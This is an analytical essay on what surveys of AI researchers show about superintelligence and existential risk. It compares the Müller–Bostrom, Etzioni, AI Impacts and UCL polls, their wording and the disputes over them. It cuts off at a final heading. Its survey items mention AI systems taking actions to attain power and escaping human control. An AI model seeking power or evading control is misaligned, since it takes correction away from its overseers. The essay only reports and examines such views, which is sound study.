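# Do surveys of AI researchers show agreement that superintelligence is the most urgent problem?

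## What would count as agreement on the most urgent problem?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask them when they expect machines to match or surpass human abilities, what good and harm they expect to follow, and which problems deserve attention. Much of the interest in their answers comes from the debate over superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. Nobody has built one, so nobody can measure its dangers directly, and the debate has to rely on expert opinion instead. People who warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity cite these surveys, as do people who think such warnings distract from harms already under way.

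Both sides can do this because two well-known survey results seem to conflict. In October 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a broader pool of authors, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how the press reported the earlier result as researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat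 of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers her title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

The two teams drew on different samples, but one person could have contributed to both results. AI Impacts asked for a probability and UCL asked for a top choice, and neither answer can be worked out from the other. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but worries most about faked videos in elections would be among the 58% in the AI Impacts survey, but not among the 3% in UCL's.

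### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they perform far worse than a human brain in many fields. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes a similar definition from his 2014 book. Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They reserve the word for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task, and suggest picturing tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on a single problem for ten years. A machine that was much smarter than the best individual in every field, but could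 not match the field of biology as a whole, would meet only Bostrom's definition.

AI Impacts built its main questions around high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined for respondents as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of adoption, and to ignore roles such as jury service where being human is part of the job. A machine could meet this definition by a small margin, so HLMI need not be superintelligence. The survey team asked separately how soon after HLMI there might be AI "vastly better" than humans. In an older survey, from 2012–13, HLMI meant something easier to achieve, a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence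 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. It means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, but writers define that level differently. Genewein and colleagues use the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks, while Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance or better at most economically valuable work. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, AGI has to outperform the best human scientists at research. O'Donovan and colleagues gave their respondents no definition, and they warn readers about this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute, because the word "intelligence" both describes a system and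 evaluates it. Two respondents who agree that AGI is coming may therefore expect quite different machines.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is a poor criterion, since humanity will die out eventually even if all goes well, and the catastrophe is dying out too early. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) also counts as existential catastrophes futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates permanently or develops in an irreparably flawed way. AI Impacts used the narrower phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in its most direct questions.

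The control problem, which many writers call the alignment problem, is the problem of making very capable AI pursue what people want and stay correctable. AI Impacts introduced it to respondents through an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The control problem and existential risk overlap, but either can occur without the other. Terrorists might use an AI they fully control to design a virus that kills everyone, while an uncontrolled trading program might ruin a bank without threatening civilisation. The UCL team sorted its free-text answers into separate categories for "existential risk" and "alignment and control", so the 3% does not include everyone who worried about losing control of AI.

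### Five claims that people run together

Arguments from the surveys often slide between five claims:

1. An AI catastrophe is possible.
2. It is likely enough to matter.
3. The control problem is important.
4. Work on the control problem is more valuable now than other work.
5. The control problem is the most urgent problem of all.

Possibility is the easiest of these to accept. Anyone who gives a probability above zero has accepted it, but may still think the subject is a waste of time.

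Calling a catastrophe "likely enough to matter" is a value judgement, because it depends on how bad the outcome would be. Most people would accept a 5% chance of rain but not a 5% chance of their plane crashing. Bostrom breaks the seriousness of a risk into scope (how many it affects), severity (how badly) and probability, and a survey that collects probabilities measures only one of these. The AI Impacts question about long-run outcomes also told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever build it could answer 5% on that assumption but put the overall probability much lower. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey and, speaking to Scientific American, objected to this assumption among other things.

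A researcher can think the control problem important without expecting any catastrophe. Software that follows the letter of an instruction but misses its purpose is a nuisance at every level of capability, and an engineer may want the problem solved for that reason alone. A problem may also be serious but not worth much effort this year, perhaps because nobody knows what the dangerous machine will look like, or because enough people are already working on it. After presenting Russell's argument, Grace and colleagues asked separately whether it pointed at an important problem, how valuable it would be to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it was.

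To call control the most urgent problem, a researcher would have to compare it with every other problem. They could rate work on control above nearly all other work and still put one thing ahead of it.

Words such as "concern" and "worry" make it easier to confuse one claim with another. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, and they concede that a high rating might mean that a scenario would be disastrous, is likely, or both. UCL's "most worries you" question has the same ambiguity, and it records only a first choice. If a respondent considered extinction a very close second to misinformation, the results may not show it.

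### Most urgent among what?

"Most urgent" has no meaning until someone names the alternatives, and the debate over superintelligence uses at least three sets of them.

One comparison is between superintelligence and other problems in AI research, such as making models more reliable, cheaper to train, or easier to interpret. AI Impacts asked researchers to compare the control problem with "other problems in AI". This is also the comparison AI researchers are best placed to make, since choosing between research problems is part of their job.

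Superintelligence can also be compared with the other harms AI might do, from fraud and unemployment to the entrenchment of dictators. UCL's question concerns this comparison. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, made the same comparison when he told Scientific American that talk of extinction draws attention away from "mundane but much more urgent issues that are happening right now". Knowing how AI systems work helps in judging which harms are more urgent, but so does knowing about labour markets, elections and crime, and a computer scientist may have no special insight into those subjects.

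The widest set is every problem in the world, including nuclear war, pandemics, poverty and climate change. The survey questions behind the 58% and the 3% did not ask respondents to compare AI with any of these. Even if all AI researchers agreed that AI was the most urgent problem in the world, their agreement would be weak evidence, because they are not experts on the other problems. A person could consistently hold that control is the most urgent problem in AI research, that disinformation is the most urgent harm from AI, and that the most urgent problem in the world has nothing to do with AI.

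How broadly people define a problem also affects its rank. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" will rank above "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it. In a poll that counts only first choices, splitting a problem can have the opposite effect, because if the pollster divides one broad worry into four narrow ones, each gets a fraction of the votes.

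### Why a probability does not settle a priority

To estimate how much good one more person or dollar would do, 80,000 Hours multiplies three quantities: the scale of a problem, how much of it extra effort would solve, and how neglected it is. The probability of a catastrophe is only one part of scale, so two people can agree on that probability and still disagree about everything else in the estimate.

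As an example with invented figures, suppose two researchers each put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. A funder asks them whether to start a large research programme on the control problem now or spend the same money on a health programme that both researchers expect to save 100,000 lives.

| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Lives lost if it happens | 80 billion, counting some future generations | 8 billion, counting only people alive now |
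| Share of the risk the programme would remove | 1% | 0.01% |
| Share of that benefit lost by waiting | 50% | 10% |
| Expected lives saved by starting now | 20 million | 4,000 |

The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it. For Researcher A, it is 0.05 × 80 billion × 0.01 × 0.5. Researcher A expects powerful machines soon and thinks today's methods would carry over to them, so by A's figures the control programme is 200 times better than the health programme. Researcher B expects powerful machines late in the century and thinks that people who can study the real machines will do most of the useful work, so by B's figures the health programme is 25 times better than the control programme.

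Researchers A and B would still disagree if their forecasts were more precise. If Researcher B became certain of extinction, the control programme would save 80,000 expected lives, still fewer than the health programme. Researcher A would prefer the control programme until the probability fell below one in 4,000. Their rankings therefore can't be inferred from their probabilities anywhere between 0.025% and 100%. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given policy action would change the odds.

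Bostrom would reply that Researcher B has the stakes wrong. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10 million billion (10<sup>16</sup>) lives could still be lived. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. If B accepted 10<sup>16</sup> as the number of lives at stake and remained just as pessimistic about the research, the control programme would save five billion expected lives. The argument is powerful if one accepts its premise, which Bostrom states, that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject that premise. The argument also gives less help with the choice between AI and other threats to humanity's survival. A war or pandemic that ended the species would prevent the same future lives, so the ranking still depends on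 likelihood, timing and whether the work would succeed.

### What "agreement" requires

Survey reports usually summarize a range of answers with one of three numbers. Suppose nine researchers gave the chance of catastrophe as 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60%. The median, or middle answer, would be 5%. The mean would be 12%, because the 60% answer raises it. The share who answered 5% or more would be five out of nine, or 56%.

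All three numbers are correct, and each suits a different headline. "Researchers see a 5% chance" describes exactly one of the nine. "More than half see at least a 5% chance" adds little, because a median of 5% already means that at least half of the answers are 5% or higher. It would be wrong to report that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe, a misreading of the median that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) corrects.

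None of these figures shows whether the nine agree. The median would be the same if all of them had answered 5%, so we have to look at the spread. In the imaginary group, even the middle five answers run from 1% to 10%, and it would be odd to call a tenfold difference a shared estimate.

The size of majority that counts as "agreement" is a matter of convention. Grace and colleagues use "broad agreement" for a view shared by 70% of respondents, which is a sensible minimum for a yes-or-no claim if most of the rest are undecided and not firmly opposed. The 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance are a majority but fall short of that minimum, so the field is still divided. For a numerical estimate, the middle half of the answers should fall within, say, a factor of three. For "the most urgent problem", more than half of respondents should choose the same problem from a stated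 list. A worry that leads a list of fifty with 11% of the vote is the most common answer, but it doesn't show agreement, because nearly nine in ten respondents chose something else. The result should also hold when the question is reworded, because a majority that depends on the wording doesn't reflect a settled opinion.

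## How did surveys become evidence in this dispute?

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, asking among other things about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe both polls as forerunners of their own 2012–13 poll. That poll was included in a bestselling book, and AI researchers disputed it in print.

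### The Müller–Bostrom survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey. The first group was participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. The second was participants in a pair of Oxford meetings on AGI in December 2012, which the two men organised or hosted. The third was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

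They coined the term HLMI for the survey because they feared that phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with one camp. Their definition of HLMI was the less demanding one, requiring machines only to match a typical human in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming no major disruption to science, or ticked "never". They then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. Finally, they assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

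| Group | Answers | 50% chance of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of "on balance bad" | Chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
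| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

The dates and the superintelligence column are medians, and the two outcome columns are means. For the whole sample, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those medians exclude everyone who ticked "never", which was only seven people for the 50% date but 28 for the 90% date. Counting those answers as later than any year would probably make the median 90% date later than 2075.

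Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The figure was 31%, and it depended heavily on who answered. Participants at conferences the two men had organised or hosted gave 115 of the 170 responses. The figure was 21% among the most cited authors and 19% among the Greek researchers. The gap is wider for existential catastrophe alone, which the AGI participants rated three times as probable as the most cited authors did. The heading over these results also refers to the impact of superintelligence, but the question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

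Some people who disagreed with the survey's premise did not take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." The invitation to the most cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a sceptic could guess what the answers were for. To check whether people who had not replied held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to respond, and three did. Their answers did not suggest that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three people were too few to settle the matter.

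In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave better evidence of a skew. He pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, and that the largest and keenest group, the AGI participants, worked in a specialism whose members might be expected to predict early success. In early 2017 he used the same definition of HLMI to survey 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of a news website. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers. Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 2040 was therefore much closer to the estimate of educated laypeople than to that of the AI authors. Walsh did not ask about good and bad outcomes, so his survey can't be used to correct the 31% figure.

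### What Bostrom did with the results

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gave the definition of HLMI and the median dates, as AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* records, and used them as evidence about timing, though he did not rely on them heavily. He wrote that his argument did not assume that humanity was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and that he thought the survey medians gave too little probability to late arrival. He argued for the danger by reasoning about what a superintelligent system would do if its goals were slightly wrong, and no poll of researchers could establish or refute that reasoning.

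Müller and Bostrom relied more on the results in the survey paper itself. They argued that since experts thought superintelligence likely within a few decades and "quite possibly bad for humanity", this was reason enough to study its impact. They then made a more modest argument, that they knew of no compelling reason to think progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would turn out well. The modest argument is sturdier because it does not depend on any questionnaire.

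### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought that alarming headlines about AI could be traced largely to Bostrom, whose data he considered poor. In a September 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, he complained that Bostrom's book omitted the response rates and question wording and relied on data collected in Greece. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both the rates and the wording. Etzioni had a point about Greece, since 69 of the 170 responses came from the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association.

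He had a poll of his own to set against theirs. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question began by quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which sets the bar at far surpassing the best individual human minds in nearly every field. It ended, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the same four options and percentages as Etzioni's article, and they convert exactly into people:

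| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Forty-four fellows gave their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Peter Norvig of Google. The bioethics news site BioEdge presented the poll as showing what AI experts thought of Bostrom's predictions.

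This survey had a better sample of eminent AI researchers than Müller and Bostrom's, with 80 of them against 29 and a higher response rate. But its question was much worse. Walsh called it ambiguous and said the answer options were too coarse for a proper comparison with the earlier survey. A fellow who thought superintelligence had a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 50% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving would have had to choose one answer, presumably "in more than 25 years", and the survey would not have recorded the 30%.

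### Does "more than 25 years away" mean "not a threat"?

Stuart Russell, whose argument about the control problem AI Impacts later put to its respondents, was one of the 54 fellows who chose "in more than 25 years." He did not think this answer denied that a threat existed. Within weeks, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, published a reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, with three main objections.

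They objected first that Etzioni, unlike Bostrom, had not asked anyone about a threat. More than half of the most cited authors who answered the Müller–Bostrom survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Second, they said the two sets of results agreed. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent had put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, so it was predictable that most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed would put superintelligence even further away. Third, they said a danger can be real even if it is distant, as with the worst effects of climate change. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable."

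The third objection matters most, and it succeeds. Etzioni asked the fellows only when superintelligence would arrive, which is a separate question from how much harm it would do. Of his four options, only "never" rules out a threat from superintelligence, and 20 people chose it. The other 60 could have held any view about the danger.

"More than 25 years" implies "nothing to worry about yet" only with a further premise about how long it takes to prepare. If superintelligence is 40 years away, safety research that takes 10 years can wait for decades, but research that takes 50 is already late. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had argued for an early start on this basis. It predicted a later arrival of HLMI than AI scientists tended to, but said that securing a good outcome would probably need several decades of research and coordination.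 Etzioni's poll contains nothing about preparation time, and its longest option was too broad to help. That option covered both people who expected superintelligence in 2045 and a respondent who wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." That respondent could reasonably leave the problem to later generations, but someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have less reason to.

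The timing of superintelligence does affect how urgent the problem is, because research done now may not fit a machine that is still far off. Etzioni could have argued from his results that the control problem was not yet the best use of a researcher's time. He came close to this in the body of the article, where he listed "the potential risk of superintelligence" among valid concerns about AI and applied his conclusion only to predictions that superintelligence was on the foreseeable horizon. The poll was fair evidence against newspapers that implied it was nearly here, since none of the 80 leading researchers expected it within ten years. But the headline presented the poll as evidence about whether superintelligence was dangerous, when the finding was only about when it would arrive.

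Dafoe and Russell overreached too. Their "more than half" refers to 29 people, and it combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance. On average, those 29 gave existential catastrophe a probability of 8%. The alternative headline about inevitability was presumably a joke at Etzioni's expense, but it has the same fault as his, because a fellow who thought superintelligence was probable but not certain had to choose a date. The two surveys may also agree less fully than Dafoe and Russell said. A quarter of the fellows answered "never", while 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave that answer when asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and 16.5% when asked about a 90% chance. The fellows were considering a far more capable machine, which may explain the difference.

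Etzioni replied briefly in November 2016. He apologised for printing an anonymous fellow's comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He conceded nothing about using predicted arrival dates for superintelligence to judge its danger, saying only that he and his critics differed on many details and that "time will tell".

### The first AI Impacts survey

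Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with Dafoe and two others, ran a third survey in May and June 2016, before Etzioni published his results. They cannot have designed it as a reply to his article, but it addressed several weaknesses of both his poll and Müller and Bostrom's.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) chose to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, so nobody could accuse them of picking people for their views. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that they contacted 1,634 authors and 352 responded, a rate of 21%, which was lower than in either earlier survey. To keep opinions about risk from affecting who replied, the team offered money and left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation. The welcome page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, mentions only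 "progress in artificial intelligence" and a time of 12 minutes. Grace (2017) explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that people discovered the question about human extinction only after they had started the survey. This guarded against sceptics declining at the outset, as Dreyfus had, though a quarter of those who agreed to take part dropped out before reaching the question. Grace wrote that the views of those who never answered, who outnumbered respondents by nearly four to one, were unknown.

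The team also replaced Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI with the stricter version that covers every task, because they feared that people had taken the original to mean a fairly low level of performance. They asked for numbers, whereas Etzioni had offered four answers to choose from. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist by set dates.

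The two forms should produce matching answers, but they did not. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. A second comparison produced a larger gap. Some respondents first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines would be able to do all occupations. Their median for a 50% chance was 90 years, even though a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Müller and Bostrom had used only the first form, which on this evidence produces earlier dates.

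Grace and her team kept the earlier five-point scale for outcomes almost unchanged, but replaced "existential catastrophe" with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad result. The median respondent gave that result a 5% probability. This figure is not directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which was a mean, came from a different group, and concerned a machine that would be easier to build. Grace's team also added questions about Russell's argument, including some about priorities, which neither earlier survey had covered. Of the respondents, 70% called the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

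The survey had ties to one side of the dispute. Dafoe went on to co-write the reply to Etzioni, respondents read an argument by Russell with no counter-argument beside it, and Grace and colleagues thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work and his institute for supporting it. If these ties biased the questions, they probably biased them towards concern, which makes the low ranking respondents gave to work on the problem more believable.

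According to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, at least 20 news outlets, blogs and trade sites discussed the results, and most of those that mentioned the 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction described it as low. AI Impacts instead saw "broad support" for the arguments of AI safety researchers. Grace thought it notable that scientists would give their own project such a chance, although she allowed that people might just be misusing small probabilities. Introducing an interview with her, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) reported that she regarded researchers' guesses about the future of AI as only weak evidence.

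## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity would be "extremely bad". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists The New York Times, The Economist and Vox among the outlets that cited the 2022 survey. The 5% median does not mean that researchers agree on the risk, because individual answers varied widely and some shifted with the wording of the question.

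### How the surveys worked

For the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and invited a random half, because another group was surveying the rest. They received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In 2023 they invited every author they could reach from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and offered each participant $50. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Authors from the four added venues gave much the same answers as those from NeurIPS and ICML. The two surveys were published together in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

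Most questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so comparisons over time are fairly safe. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the team put most questions only to a random subset of respondents, so a low number of answers doesn't necessarily mean that people refused to answer. In 2023, only 655 people estimated the chance of extinction within 100 years because the others received a different version of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 97% of respondents answered the general question about long-run outcomes, and 95% answered one of three questions about extinction.

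Random assignment also helps test the questions. Because each respondent sees a randomly chosen version, a large difference between the answers to two versions almost certainly comes from the wording and not from the people.

### Four questions about extinction

Every respondent answered the general question from 2016 about the long-run outcome of HLMI, where the worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each was asked one of three direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The version with a time limit was new in 2023.

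| What respondents estimated | Respondents, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 51% |
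| The same, from "future AI advances" and "within the next 100 years" | 655 | – | 5% | – | 14.4% | 41% |

One sentence in the journal paper describes the direct-question figures in the last column as the share who gave "greater than 10%". That can't be right, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the control question, its median would also have been above 10%. The paper's abstract correctly says "at least a 10% chance".

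The median probability given for extinction through a failure to control AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd, because the first is included in the second and so can't be more probable. AI Impacts called the result "weirdly more" in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and suggested two explanations. One was noise, since fewer than 170 people had answered each version of the question. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

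The gap appeared again in 2023, with far more respondents. The two means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so noise is no longer a good explanation. Naming a mechanism may make a catastrophe easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking what would happen if control failed.

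In 2023, the mean answer to the general question was a 9% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, while the same pool of people gave means of 14% to 19% on the direct questions. The general figure should be higher, since the question assumes that HLMI exists, which if anything should make disaster more likely, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps it was lower because the general question made people divide 100% among five outcomes, only two of them bad, whereas a direct question asked them to think about one terrible event in isolation. Grace and colleagues took the similar medians as a sign that most of the "extremely bad" futures people imagined involved extinction or disempowerment, but the means give that reading less support.

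None of the four questions mentions superintelligence. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines "vastly better" than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Many people answering the extinction questions may therefore have had something like superintelligence in mind, but others could have been thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus. In another part of the 2023 survey, respondents judged how likely some AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. They thought systems were least likely to "take actions to attain power", a trait central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction.

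The questions also leave it unclear how many respondents expect literal extinction. AI Impacts concedes that extinction itself may account for only a small share of the probability, with the rest going to severe disempowerment or some other disaster. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes when they had the chance.

### One median, many opinions

A single figure can hide wide disagreement, and one extreme answer can change the mean a lot. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 60%, the mean would fall to 7.2% and the median would still be 5%.

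On the question about future AI advances, the median answer in 2023 was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of that range can't be above the median, so the top was at least 4.8 times the bottom. Even if answers within a factor of three count as agreement, these were too spread out to be a shared estimate. On the general question about the chance of an extremely bad outcome, a quarter of the 2022 respondents answered 0%, while 48% answered 10% or more. In 2023, one respondent in ten answered at least 25%.

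People who quote the results often leave out this spread. The science news site IFLScience called the 5% median a "mean". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) correctly quotes the mean for the next 100 years as 14.4%, almost three times the median, though it adds that individual estimates run from roughly zero to near certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, citing as part of its evidence the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The majority, 62%, gave it a lower chance.

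The median describes what researchers believe better than the mean does, as long as it is reported with the spread. The mean could suit a government that has no idea which researchers are right and so treats every answer as equally credible. The few very high answers would then rightly raise its estimate. But the mean gives just as much weight to an answer from someone who misread the question or exaggerated.

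### Optimists who allow for disaster

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Those optimists were about a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) and more than half of the much-quoted 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

A researcher can expect a good outcome and still see some chance of catastrophe. For example, a respondent might give 25% to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one. Overall, this respondent thinks a good outcome is more than four times as likely as a bad one (65% to 15%). A journalist could describe them either as an optimist or as a scientist who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe.

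Many pessimists were uncertain too. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. This fits AI Impacts' statement in January 2024 that there were "few confident optimists or pessimists". In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the polling firm Generation Lab, 72% said they were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". That is close to the 68% in the AI Impacts survey, but a question about general optimism doesn't show how many of the professors also saw a small chance of catastrophe.

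A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% doesn't necessarily agree with the people raising the alarm. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### Has the estimate changed?

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean went from 9% to 14% and back to 9%. Between the last two surveys, the share of respondents who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The answers to this general question alone suggest that researchers had become less worried by late 2023.

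The evidence for any trend in researchers' estimates of catastrophe is weak. On the direct questions, the mean probability given to extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.4%. Only 149 and 162 people answered these questions in 2022, so the comparison could miss a modest change.

It is surprising that researchers did not give a higher chance of catastrophe in the second survey. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity. The researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI also moved from 2060 to 2047. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome changed more clearly, falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and staying there in 2023.

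### Two surveys with different wording

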